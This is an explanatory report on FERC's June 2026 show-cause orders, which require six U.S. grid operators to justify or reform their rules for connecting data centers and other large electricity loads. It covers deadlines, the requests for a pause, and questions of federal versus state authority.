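# FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting data centers and other large loads to the grid

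## What are the June 2026 orders about, and how does a data center get grid power?

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates the U.S. interstate electricity grid, issued six orders about data centers, factories and other very large users of electricity. Each order went to one of the six regional grid operators under FERC's authority and to the utilities that own the lines there. FERC provisionally found that the operators' rules appear unlawful because they don't adequately address these customers. It gave each operator 60 days to defend its rules or explain what changes would fix them, which is why these are called "show cause" orders. The gaps FERC listed concern how operators study requests for service, who pays for new lines, and what operators offer to customers that can cut their use or that are located beside a power plant.

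The June 2026 orders opened six legal cases. They change no tariff, prescribe no rules that an operator must adopt and put no immediate obligation on any customer, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Understanding the cases requires some knowledge of how American utilities and grid operators sell the use of the grid.

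### Who runs the grid, and by what rules

The Federal Power Act gives FERC's five commissioners authority over the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce and over wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The states regulate most of the rest. In its June 18 order to the grid operator PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC acknowledged that states decide the terms of retail sales to a data center, which companies may make those sales, and where a developer may build. How much authority FERC has over the connection itself is disputed.

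A grid operator (a regional transmission organization or independent system operator, abbreviated RTO/ISO) runs the high-voltage lines of many companies as one network. It decides from minute to minute which power plants run, operates the wholesale electricity markets and plans new lines. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of 13 states between Chicago and the mid-Atlantic coast. The other five that received orders are the Midcontinent operator (MISO), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) on the Great Plains, and the operators for California (CAISO), New England (ISO-NE) and New York (NYISO).

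The lines belong to transmission owners, most of them utilities. FERC addressed the PJM order to PJM and 45 transmission owners because the owners have the right to propose changes to some of the rules at issue.

Those rules are in the tariff, the rates and terms on file with FERC under which a grid operator provides service. An operator may charge only what its tariff allows, and it must offer the same terms to every customer in the same position. If the tariff has no procedure for studying a very large new customer, the customer and its utility have no rule to cite on how long the study should take or what it should cover.

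### How a data center gets power

A load is anything that draws power. Engineers measure its size in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. For the June orders, FERC suggested defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of 50 MW or more, connects to a line above 69 kilovolts, and is not co-located with a power plant.

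A data center seldom buys anything directly from the grid operator. Its developer applies to the local utility, which buys transmission service from the grid operator to bring the power in and sells the data center electricity at retail. FERC calls the party entitled to buy transmission service the Eligible Customer. A data center can be the Eligible Customer only where state law, or a voluntary offer by the utility, lets a retail customer buy transmission separately from energy. This is why all the June documents refer to transmission service to Eligible Customers "on behalf of large loads".

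Most utilities use network integration transmission service (NITS). The utility designates the power plants it will rely on and the loads it must serve, and the operator lets it use the whole regional network to move power from those plants to those loads. The older alternative, point-to-point service, reserves capacity between named points where power enters and leaves the grid.

In PJM, the request for a physical connection goes to the transmission owner. Each owner has its own studies and requirements, and some have written special procedures for very large customers. The owner determines whether its lines and substations can carry the new demand and plans any local construction needed. PJM checks only that these local projects do not harm the wider network before it adds them to the regional plan. A utility that already takes network service then notifies PJM of the new load and amends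 its service agreement. A buyer that needs a new agreement files a request with PJM, which joins the same queue as new power plants and goes through up to three phases of study.

PJM keeps no queue for loads. According to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), the grid operator relies on utilities to report expected large customers when it prepares its yearly demand forecast. It uses that forecast to plan regional transmission lines and decide how much generating capacity to buy. A developer's inquiry at a utility in Ohio can therefore affect costs in New Jersey before construction begins.

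The studies are mainly meant to identify the network upgrades a request requires. A network upgrade is new or improved equipment on the shared grid, such as a larger transformer or a second line into a substation, that the operator or owner needs to provide the service. The customer's private line to the substation is not a network upgrade. Upgrades are slow to build, and their cost generally goes into the transmission rates that many customers pay, because other customers use the same equipment. Because the studies determine which upgrades are needed, they affect rates that FERC regulates, and FERC based much of its authority over the studies on this effect.

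The amount of construction a request requires depends partly on whether the service is firm or non-firm. For firm service, the operator plans the network to deliver the full amount even in the grid's most strained hour of the year, and cuts delivery only in an emergency. Non-firm service uses whatever capacity is free, and the operator interrupts it first. Utilities have traditionally bought firm service for their customers because homes and hospitals need power even when the grid is strained. A data center that could switch to its own generators or postpone some computing for a few hours a year might accept non-firm service to avoid waiting for an upgrade, but PJM's ordinary network service did not offer that option.

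### Two ways to change a tariff

The Federal Power Act requires every tariff's rates and terms to be just and reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory or preferential. The Act provides two ways to change a tariff, in separate sections, and the difference between them has shaped what the operators have done since June.

Under Section 205, the operator or a transmission owner proposes a change. FERC must accept the proposal if it is just and reasonable, even if the commissioners prefer another design. Several rules may meet this standard, and the company that files chooses among them.

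Under section 206, by contrast, FERC investigates a tariff already in force, either on its own motion or in response to a complaint. It can set a replacement only after finding that the existing tariff is unlawful. That requirement is a real burden, because a tariff can be just and reasonable even if a better alternative exists.

The June orders opened Section 206 cases. FERC made a preliminary finding, which PJM may rebut, that PJM's tariff "appears to be" unjust and unreasonable. In the same order, the commissioners "strongly encourage" PJM and its transmission owners to make Section 205 filings and offer a pause of up to 90 days for them to do so. An operator in this position has good reason to write its own proposal, because otherwise it must defend rules that FERC has already called deficient and may receive replacements it did not draft.

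### Why the old arrangements came under strain

Demand for electricity in the United States barely grew for more than a decade, and the procedures above suited those conditions. A utility could add a shopping mall or a factory to its local plan with little effect on its neighbors. FERC observed that PJM's tariff has no study provisions or requirements specific to large loads.

Forecasts of electricity demand then jumped. FERC's main figure for PJM, taken from an August 2025 letter by the chair of PJM's board, is a forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. That growth is roughly a fifth of PJM's record summer peak as of 2025, which PJM gave as 165 GW, set in 2006.

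Individual utilities described steeper changes in their comments to FERC. AES Ohio forecast over 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its peak. Exelon, the parent company of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, reported that data center demand in that utility's territory had grown 27 percent a year through June 2025. Commonwealth Edison's latest request to PJM included 11 GW of large-load demand by 2040, 6 GW more than the previous year's request. Buckeye, another commenter, put the transmission investment needed across PJM for approximately 10 GW of new load in one part of Virginia at about $12 billion. No one disputes that the sums are large, though Buckeye had reason to present the full cost because it was arguing that other customers would end up paying for such lines.

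Based on this record, FERC worried that vague procedures cause disputes over how long studies take and what they cover, and do little to deter developers from filing speculative or duplicate requests. It also worried that utilities may build unneeded upgrades for data centers that never connect.

Duplicate requests also make the forecasts doubtful, and PJM has already lowered its own. Its January 14, 2026 forecast put the 2030 peak 875 MW below the previous year's forecast, a cut of under 3 percent of the expected growth. The cuts were larger for nearer years, and Bloomberg Law's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) reports that the forecast for summer 2027 fell from about 164 GW to about 160 GW. The revision thus mostly delayed the expected growth by a few years. The American Public Power Association (2026) attributed the near-term cuts to new economic and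 electric-vehicle forecasts and to closer vetting of data center requests. Behr's *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (2026) reports that PJM still expected its summer peak to grow by 3.6 percent a year over ten years, compared with the 0.3 percent it had projected in 2021.

That January forecast was still the latest on the web page of PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* in late November 2026. PJM plans to publish the next one in January 2027, and it may well be lower. PJM now asks utilities for the contract status of each project, has them ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere for the same project, and wants firm commitments behind the near-term figures. In *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland (2026) reported in early November that PJM's utilities had reduced their large-load forecasts. Analysts at the investment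 bank Jefferies concluded that a special purchase of generating capacity, which PJM had first sized at 6,800 MW, could shrink to as little as 630 MW.

Two weeks later, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked the operator to postpone its December auction for generating capacity until it had cut data centers from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs to consumers (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

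The national forecasts have the same weakness. The *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), from the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, attributes about 55 percent of the five-year growth in utilities' forecasts to data centers and estimates that the data center portion is likely overstated by roughly 25 GW. Everyone in this debate expects demand to grow, but they disagree about how much of the forecast growth is real and when it will come. That uncertainty makes it hard to plan transmission lines, which take years to build and decades to pay off.

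### The Energy Secretary's proposal

The June orders began with an October 23, 2025 letter in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to start a rulemaking that would "rapidly accelerate" the connection of large loads (quoted by the law firm Bracewell, 2025). He acted under Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Secretary propose rules to FERC and set a deadline for a decision but leaves the decision to FERC. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

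The letter came with a draft advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for comments on an idea before it writes a rule. The draft set out 14 principles, most of which would treat large consumers of power much as FERC already treats large producers. The rules would cover loads above 20 MW, a figure that Sidley's *Bringing Data Centers to the Grid* (2025) traces to FERC's existing threshold for large generators. Applicants would pay standard study deposits, prove their projects were ready and face penalties for withdrawing, as power plant developers do.

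The department also wanted operators to study new loads together with new generation. If a data center and a power plant are built side by side, much of the power travels only a short distance, and the pair may need fewer upgrades than either would alone. Customers willing to let the operator curtail their use would get faster studies. A large load would pay 100 percent of the cost of the network upgrades it needed. This would spare other customers the cost, but a single developer would pay for equipment that others may later use.

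In the letter, Wright conceded that FERC historically "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections" (McGuireWoods, 2025), but argued that it had the authority to do so.

FERC's *Notice Inviting Comments* (2025), issued on October 27, allowed less than three weeks for initial comments. The commission then extended the deadlines by a week, to November 21 for comments and December 5 for replies. FERC received roughly 175 initial comments, according to NARUC's *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. The record eventually passed 3,500 pages.

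FERC did not issue a rule by April 30. Two weeks before that date, in the *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), the commissioners announced that they would act by the end of June instead. They agreed with Wright that reform was urgent and promised a response that would be "quick, efficient, and legally durable", as quoted in Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). With "legally durable", they alluded to the jurisdictional problem.

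In the April order, FERC also noted that in December 2025 it had told PJM to write rules for data centers located at power plants, and that in January 2026 it had approved a special study process for large loads in SPP. The commissioners encouraged other such proposals under Section 205. In its June 18 order, FERC remarked that PJM had made no filing of its own on large loads away from power plants.

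FERC chose six regional cases over the single national rule with detailed requirements that many in the industry had expected. The Energy Department did not object. In a Department of Energy (2026) statement the same day, Deputy Secretary James Danly credited FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, with "commitment to addressing Secretary Wright's directive".

### Where the orders apply

FERC's staff estimated that the six cases cover regions with about 200 million people in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia, and nearly two-thirds of the electricity load served under FERC-regulated rates. The estimates appear in *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders*, the staff's slides for the June 18 meeting. They use 2025 data plus an estimate for western utilities joining SPP.

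The two-thirds figure excludes most of Texas, so it is not a share of all American electricity use. Most of Texas is excluded because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs a network whose wholesale sales do not count as interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act. FERC therefore does not regulate the rates there, and the June orders will not directly affect a developer who builds near Dallas.

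In much of the Southeast and the interior West, utilities run their own transmission systems without a regional operator, though many have tariffs on file with FERC. The June orders do not bind these utilities, but FERC encouraged them to propose their own reforms under Section 205. It also kept the docket on Wright's proposal open in case it decides to go further.

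## What did the orders require, of whom and by when?

In each June order, FERC required the grid operator and its transmission owners to respond within 60 days, and required the operator to report within 30 days on how its region would have enough generation for existing and new large loads. Most of each order consists of FERC's reasons for thinking the existing tariff is unlawful and its ideas for better rules, which are not binding unless they become part of a tariff.

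### What FERC ordered, found and suggested

FERC let PJM and its transmission owners either defend the tariff or explain which changes would remedy the problem "if the Commission were to determine" that the tariff is unlawful. The conditional wording meant a company could describe a remedy without conceding that its current rules break the law.

PJM and the owners also had to answer briefing questions, whichever response they chose. FERC asked, for example, how much money a large customer should guarantee toward new lines and how planners should account for customers that may limit their use of the grid.

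A company that made a Section 205 filing, the route FERC preferred, had to state which of FERC's directives the filing addressed and how it resolved them.

The findings against the tariffs are not final, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so PJM keeps applying its existing tariff for now.

Many of the details that drew attention in June are only suggestions. For example, each operator may replace the 50 MW threshold for a large load with its own definition. The timetable for studies is less clearly a suggestion. FERC provisionally found that PJM's tariff appears unlawful because it lacks clear provisions for studying a request within 60 to 90 days. This finding does not require PJM to finish any study in 90 days, but an operator that proposes a much longer period will have to justify it.

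FERC suggested cost recovery agreements to PJM but did not require them. In these contracts, a large customer guarantees a minimum payment toward transmission costs. FERC told PJM to justify having a tariff without such agreements or explain how to fix it. In a statement attached to the PJM order, Commissioner David Rosner wrote that the orders "require" the agreements, but added that he would welcome other ways of protecting consumers.

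The suggestions still matter because they indicate what FERC might impose. Commissioner David LaCerte said, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", that FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### The directives

FERC opened a separate docket, or case file, for each operator. The law firm Husch Blackwell lists them as EL26-67 for PJM, EL26-68 for SPP, EL26-69 for NYISO, EL26-70 for MISO, EL26-71 for CAISO and EL26-72 for ISO-NE.

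In a fact sheet published with the orders, FERC sorted the reforms it wants into five categories:

- Applications and studies: how a customer requests service for a large load, and how the operator and owner study the request.
- Costs: public information on what network upgrades cost, and protection for other customers against paying for them.
- Co-location: the terms for a load connected on a power plant's side of the plant's link to the grid, and for customers with their own generation behind the meter.
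- Flexible service: new kinds of transmission service for customers willing and able to limit what they draw from the grid.
- Nearby generation: a process for studying power plants that serve a large load at the same site or very close by on the network.

ISO-NE, MISO, CAISO and NYISO each received five directives, while PJM and SPP each received four. FERC left co-location out of PJM's directives because it is already handling that subject in docket EL25-49, an older case in which it issued another order the same day. As a result, PJM must explain flexible service only for flexible large loads, while ISO-NE must also address services for co-located loads and customers with their own generation. SPP had already won approval for expedited studies of large loads and the generators that serve them.

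FERC gave all six regions the same deadlines, although they face very different amounts of new demand. In MISO, data center capacity has grown 43 percent a year since 2020, according to Day Pitney's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to Six RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Integration* (2026). By contrast, FERC's order to ISO-NE cited a March 2026 presentation in which the operator counted only a couple of hundred megawatts of large loads under formal study.

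### Who had to respond

The operators could not file a complete set of reforms alone, because transmission owners control parts of the tariff. A group of PJM's owners told FERC that they have exclusive rights over regional rates and rate design. They planned to file the standard cost recovery agreement and the rates for any new services themselves.

The Federal Power Act exempts city-owned utilities and many cooperatives from most rate regulation by FERC, so FERC excused five owners in PJM and 16 in New England from responding. It told the operators to answer for those owners' parts of the tariffs.

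FERC later issued errata notices (formal corrections) for the PJM and ISO-NE orders. Its August letters in those cases omit three cooperatives named in June: Allegheny Electric and Wabash Valley in PJM, and Vermont Electric in New England. So the corrections probably removed companies that FERC had named by mistake. The same letters restate the original deadlines.

Anyone else who wanted a formal role had to intervene, or ask to become a party to the case. Companies and state agencies that had already commented on the Energy Secretary's proposal had to do this again, separately for each region they cared about. Day Pitney adds that private contact with the commissioners is restricted in these cases, so outsiders have to make their arguments in formal filings.

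### The calendar

| Step | Deadline under the June orders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders ask to become parties | July 9 (21 days) | No change |
| Operators report on generation | July 20 (30 days) | ISO-NE filed its report that day |
| Operators and owners request a pause | August 3 (45 days) | PJM asked on July 28; NYISO, ISO-NE and CAISO asked on August 3 |
| Operators and owners respond | August 17 (60 days) | FERC moved the date to November 16 for PJM, NYISO and ISO-NE |
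| Outsiders reply | About September 16 (30 days after the responses) | FERC moved the date to December 16 for the same three |

FERC counted the first four periods from June 18. Under its rules, a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. The 30th day was Saturday, July 18, so the reports were due on Monday, July 20. The 45th day was Sunday, August 2, so the last day to request a pause was Monday, August 3. The 60th day was a Monday, so that deadline did not move.

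Any pause, or abeyance, would start on August 17, when the responses were due, rather than on the day FERC granted it. A full 90-day pause would end on Sunday, November 15, so the new deadline was Monday, November 16. An operator that received the full pause had five months to respond instead of two.

### How FERC handled the requests for a pause

In June, FERC warned that it would not grant pauses "reflexively" and would look "with great disfavor" on attempts to extend one. Applicants had to give a robust description of their planned tariff changes and explain specifically when they would file them. They could ask to pause some directives and respond to the others on time.

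FERC accepted comments on the requests only until August 7. An industrial customers' group, the power producer Constellation and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association supported the PJM request. A committee representing the New England states supported the ISO-NE request, and nobody filed anything in the New York case. On August 14, three days before the responses were due, FERC granted PJM and its owners the full 90 days (FERC, 2026). It sent letters with the same terms to NYISO and ISO-NE (FERC, 2026; FERC, 2026).

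FERC applied its test leniently. In the New York letter, it noted that neither group of transmission owners had given a date for any filing of its own, but it granted their requests anyway.

The operators wanted the time mainly to consult their members, who include utilities, power producers and large customers. PJM scheduled feedback sessions from July 30 to September 16 and an advisory vote for October 28. NYISO planned committee votes in mid-October, a Management Committee vote on October 28 and then a decision by its board. In New England, the members' main vote was due in November, shortly before the filing deadline. These schedules left little spare time within the 90 days.

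CAISO requested the same pause, to November 16, in its *Motion for Abeyance* (2026). State regulators in the MISO region planned for a response on November 17 if FERC granted a pause there, according to the Organization of MISO States' presentation *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO EL26-70-000, June 18, 2026* (2026).

For PJM, NYISO and ISO-NE, FERC offered to suspend the duty to respond to the show cause order for any operator or owner that made a Section 205 filing on FERC's concerns by the new date, November 16. The case would then stay paused until FERC decided otherwise. The suspension covered only the companies that filed on time, so an owner that missed that date would still have to respond.

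The operators took that route. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, that all six filed between November 13 and November 19. ISO-NE dates its filing to November 13 on its *Large Loads Integration Key Project* page. PJM had filed by November 17, when Howland (2026) described its proposal in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. On November 19, Patel (2026) counted five operators with tariff proposals at FERC in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

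The December 16 date for outside replies now matters less because it applies to responses to the show cause orders, and companies that filed proposals on time no longer have to submit those responses. Outsiders can support or oppose a proposal by commenting on the Section 205 filing, on a separate schedule.

### What deadline binds FERC now?

FERC has set no deadline for deciding the paused show cause cases, and the Federal Power Act does not impose one. But if FERC has not decided a Section 206 case within 180 days of opening it, the Act requires it to explain why and estimate when it will decide. For the June cases, the 180th day is December 15, 2026.

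The operators' own proposals follow a faster schedule. Under Section 205, a tariff change can take effect 60 days after filing unless FERC acts first or the applicant asks for a later date. Filings made between November 13 and 19 could therefore take effect in mid-January 2027. If FERC finds a filing incomplete and asks for more information, the 60 days start again when the applicant supplies it.

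FERC will therefore probably rule on the proposals before it returns to the show cause cases. If it accepts a proposal that resolves all its concerns, it can close that region's case. If it rejects a proposal, or accepts one that leaves gaps, it can resume the case. It can then write the missing rules itself once it has made a final finding against the existing tariff. In the August letters, FERC encouraged applicants that want their cases closed to specify which of its findings each tariff change resolves.

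Some parties also asked FERC to clarify the PJM order or to reconsider it, which is called rehearing. When PJM asked for its pause, it told FERC that its work on costs would consider issues raised in these recent requests. A rehearing request is normally required before an appeal in court. It does not suspend an order unless FERC says so, and FERC did not rule on the requests in its August 14 letter.

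### Refunds and existing deals

When FERC opens a Section 206 case, it must set a refund effective date. If it later finds that a rate was too high, it can order refunds of the excess that customers paid from that date onward, for up to 15 months. The law allows any date from the publication of the notice opening the case to five months later. In the PJM case, FERC chose the earliest possible date, the day the notice appeared in the *Federal Register*, to give customers "maximum protection". It did not change that date when it granted the pause.

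Refunds may matter little. Most of the provisional findings concern missing procedures, and FERC cannot refund the time a customer lost waiting for a study. Refunds are more likely for network upgrade charges, but FERC described the purpose of the PJM case as "prospective reforms".

Because of that forward-looking purpose, FERC also wants any new tariff rules to start late enough to cause minimal disruption to agreements that data centers have already made. Parties whose agreements are "nearing completion" when an operator files its new rules should get a reasonable time to finish them. The cutoff is therefore the filing date, not June 18, so a developer that began negotiating in July could still qualify if it was close to signing in November.

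FERC did not define "nearing completion" and did not promise extra time to developers that have only made an inquiry. The protection is not automatic, because each operator or owner proposes its own transition period and FERC decides whether it is reasonable. In the June orders, FERC asked for more information on how long that period should be, which suggests that it had not decided.

### What the orders left unchanged

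The companies that FERC ordered to respond do not include any data centers. The orders will affect a developer only indirectly, when new tariff rules change the service its utility can buy or the contract the developer has to sign.

FERC also set no deadline for connecting a data center. Its 60-to-90-day figure covers only studying a request, not building any network upgrades the study identifies.

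## Why six orders instead of a national rule, and does FERC have the authority?

On the eve of its June 18 meeting, FERC removed the docket on the Energy Secretary's October 2025 proposal (the DOE proposal) from its agenda and added six new cases, one for each grid operator, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. The switch also changed the legal question. To adopt a rule like the DOE proposal, FERC would have had to decide whether it may regulate retail customers' connections to the grid, which states have historically handled. In the six orders, FERC claimed a narrower authority, over the transmission service that a utility buys to supply those customers.

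### Why FERC chose separate cases

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued in a statement attached to the PJM order that a national rule would take too long. FERC would have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, issue a final rule and answer requests for rehearing. Grid operators and utilities would then file tariff changes to comply, usually in several rounds. FERC began work on Order No. 2023, its rule on connecting new power plants, in July 2021, and the compliance process was still unfinished in June 2026. It proposed Order No. 2222, which opened wholesale markets to groups of small resources such as home batteries, in November 2016. Almost ten years later, some operators had still not fully implemented their approved market rules.

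Swett conceded that a rule on large loads might not take that long. The separate cases have moved quickly so far, and all the operators filed within about five months. FERC took two years to go from its first notice to the final version of Order No. 2023, so a rule proposed in June 2026 would probably still be a draft. FERC may still reject some of the operators' proposals, which would add months.

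Her other argument was that the regions had grown more different since October 2025. SPP and PJM, for instance, had already begun reforms. The regions also differ in how they divide the work between operators and transmission owners, and FERC did not want to disturb PJM's arrangement. A national rule would have needed exceptions for these differences. In its press release, FERC called a one-size-fits-all approach "not the current most efficient solution", and the word "current" leaves room for a rule later.

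The law gives FERC wide freedom to issue separate orders instead of a national rule. Swett cited *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), in which the Supreme Court left the choice between a general rule and individual orders largely to the agency. She also cited *Central Hudson v. FERC* (2025), in which an appeals court noted that FERC has long let different grid operators follow different rules. A lawsuit arguing that FERC had to write a national rule would therefore probably fail.

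Separate cases may also hold up better in court. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), energy analysts said the orders protect FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. Jennifer Danis of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank, expected each operator to answer with facts from its own region, which would give FERC a more detailed record to rely on in court. An operator is also unlikely to sue over a tariff it wrote itself, although its customers and the states might.

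### Objections to the separate cases

White & Case called it an open question whether FERC's record can support a final finding under Section 206, because most of the evidence comes from a general rulemaking. FERC acknowledged in the PJM order that it relied throughout on comments about the DOE proposal and on discussions in a joint forum of federal and state regulators.

How much this matters depends on what FERC has to prove. FERC can show that PJM's tariff has no study process for large loads just by reading the tariff, but it needs evidence of harm in that region to show that the gap makes the tariff unlawful. It has some evidence for PJM, where utilities forecast gigawatts of new demand and the power producer Vistra complained that PJM's tariff and manuals lack detail on how new loads are studied. FERC would have a harder time showing harm in New England, which has far fewer large loads.

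The operators' responses were supposed to fill such gaps in the regional evidence, but operators that filed tariff proposals instead no longer have to respond. If FERC rejects a proposal and resumes that region's case, it may have to collect the evidence then, unless the rejected filing already contains it.

White & Case also warned that six simultaneous cases could make it hard for outsiders to take part. The burden is heaviest for national groups with small staffs, since a state's consumer advocate usually needs to follow only one or two regions.

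FERC did not offer these groups any relief. Commissioner Judy Chang urged everyone to participate fully, because the restrictions on private contact in Section 206 cases make it harder for commissioners to gather facts informally. She noted that the restrictions also cover conversations with state regulators. The commissioners could have spoken with those regulators more freely in a general rulemaking, which is an awkward drawback because FERC chose the Section 206 procedure partly out of respect for the states.

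The regional rules have begun to diverge. In November, Howland reported that PJM had proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, or publishing costs. A developer comparing sites in several regions will have to learn different rules for each. FERC gave the operators similar directives, which should limit the differences, but it cannot reject a Section 205 filing just because another region has a better rule. Swett saw the variety as an advantage.

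The six orders don't cover regions without a grid operator. Swett wrote that she was "under no illusion" that the problems stop at the borders of the six regions. According to White & Case, she said at the meeting that FERC might use the open docket on the DOE proposal to deal with other utilities later. For now, FERC has encouraged those utilities to propose reforms but has not set a deadline.

Some transmission providers that the orders don't bind may still follow similar rules. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission network, is reworking its procedures for grid access and may use the results of the FERC cases as guidance, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*.

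### FERC's argument for its authority

In the PJM order, FERC started from its authority over interstate transmission. Its duty to keep transmission rates just and reasonable also covers practices that directly affect those rates.

A data center is normally a retail customer, so FERC had to show that its authority over transmission extends beyond the wholesale market. It cited *New York v. FERC* (2002), in which the Supreme Court upheld its authority over unbundled retail transmission, meaning delivery that a utility sells to a retail customer separately from the energy. The Court found nothing in the Federal Power Act that limits FERC's transmission authority to wholesale deliveries. It also allowed FERC to leave to the states bundled retail service, in which the customer pays one price for energy and delivery.

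Many data centers buy bundled service, in which a utility sells them power and delivery together. FERC therefore based its claim of authority mainly on the transmission service that the Eligible Customer, usually a utility, buys under a federal tariff. FERC regulates the terms of that service even when the power goes to retail customers.

FERC also defined transmission service "on behalf of large loads" broadly. Besides formal applications for new service, the phrase covers requests for a new or modified delivery point and large loads that a utility with network service counts in the growth it reports.

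The study determines the network upgrades whose cost goes into transmission rates. FERC therefore concluded that the study process "directly affects" those rates, and that the commission has exclusive authority to make sure the process is just and reasonable.

The word "directly" matters because of *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (*EPSA*, 2016), in which the Supreme Court upheld a FERC rule on how much grid operators pay customers for cutting their electricity use. The rule influenced how much power people bought at retail, but the Court held that FERC was regulating the wholesale market and had not taken over the states' role. The Court also accepted that FERC may regulate a practice because of its effect on wholesale rates only if that effect is direct. Otherwise FERC could claim authority over almost anything that influences the price of power, including the market for steel.

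The study of a large load passes this test fairly easily, because transmission customers pay for the equipment it calls for. A local study that a utility does for its own bundled retail customer is a harder case. A state commission could argue that the utility is only deciding how to provide retail service, which the state regulates. FERC reduced the conflict by letting transmission owners keep doing these studies. It provisionally found only that the tariff should describe clearly and consistently how they do them.

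FERC applied the same reasoning to costs. Upgrade costs are inputs to transmission rates, so FERC wrote that it must address the risk of one transmission customer paying for equipment another needed. Its authority over costs stops at the wholesale level, and it acknowledged that it cannot decide how much of a transmission charge ends up on a household's bill.

FERC has firmer precedent for the part of the orders that covers power plants near data centers. It has regulated the connection of generators to the interstate grid for more than two decades, and a federal appeals court upheld its standard rules for those connections in *NARUC v. FERC* (2007). In the PJM order, FERC reasoned that planning to serve a large load nearby does not remove a power plant from federal jurisdiction.

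### What stays with the states

Besides retail sales and the siting and construction of large loads, FERC left these matters to the states:

- resource planning and the mix of power plants in the state
- local distribution lines
- how utilities recover federally approved transmission charges from their retail customers

The last item may matter most for household bills. If a utility owes $100 million a year in transmission charges, its state commission decides how to split that cost between households and data centers. State regulators in more than half the country have already approved special retail tariffs for large loads, according to Commissioner David Rosner. FERC wrote that its findings on cost recovery agreements are "in no way intended to preempt" such measures.

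FERC wants to give the states better information. At a February 2026 meeting of the federal-state forum, the chair of Iowa's utility commission told FERC states "can't assign the cost to the causer" when they cannot see what drove the cost. The June orders would have grid operators publish the cost of upgrades for large loads. FERC also asked state regulators whether the data it described would be detailed enough.

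This division limits FERC's ability to keep its promises. Swett said at the meeting that "free riding" by data centers was not an option, but White & Case pointed out that states still control the main tools for preventing it.

In October 2026, FERC applied the same jurisdictional limit to a grid operator, finding that PJM's plan to curtail large loads without matching new generation intrudes on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

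### The broader claim in the DOE proposal

The Energy Secretary had asked for much more. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, he argued that connecting a large load to the transmission system "falls squarely" within FERC's jurisdiction. FERC used almost the same phrase in the PJM order, but only for "certain aspects of the process", mainly the study of transmission service.

The Energy Department reasoned that connection is an essential part of open access to the grid, so large loads need minimum federal terms just as generators do. It said these terms would not affect state authority over retail sales or power plant siting. Many state regulators disagreed. A large load is usually a utility's retail customer, and the conditions for connecting it are hard to separate from the conditions for selling it power.

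The DOE proposal would have had FERC set standard procedures and agreements for a data center's own connection. Under the June orders, the developer still applies to the local utility, and the state regulator oversees much of that relationship. New federal rules would apply to the transmission service used to supply the data center, although the utility could pass many of the requirements on in its contract with the data center.

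FERC neither accepted nor rejected the department's legal theory. It wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads "at this time". That leaves its authority over those aspects undecided, according to *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), from the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report. The most important of these aspects is probably the physical connection of a retail customer.

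Steptoe adds that FERC bypassed the question of whether large loads are themselves Eligible Customers. Still, *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*, by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, describes the orders as among FERC's most explicit statements on the boundary between federal and state authority over large loads.

The statute the Secretary of Energy used requires FERC to "consider and take final action" on his proposal within reasonable time limits that he sets, as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Ensuring the Timely and Orderly Interconnection of Large Loads* (2025). FERC acted in six other dockets and left the one on his proposal open, so on a strict reading it arguably still owes him a decision. The Department of Energy praised the orders and has shown no sign of demanding that decision.

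Bloomberg Law reported that the Secretary's request had raised questions about FERC's independence while President Trump was trying to remove members of other independent agencies. Swett presented the orders as a way to carry out the Secretary's goals. But FERC declined to adopt the Secretary's broadest legal claim, which suggests that it made its own judgment about the law.

### The commissioners' statements

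All five commissioners supported the PJM order, and each wrote a separate statement. They disagreed most about how hard FERC should push if the operators' proposals fall short.

Commissioner David LaCerte was the most forceful. Besides warning that FERC would dictate solutions to operators that failed to provide them, he wrote that he was "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball, if needed". He cited *New York v. FERC* to support his view that FERC had shown considerable restraint in the June orders and had much broader authority over transmission than it had used. He also conceded that the federal government "generally does not come up with the best solutions", and he reminded the operators that writing the first draft gives them a real advantage.

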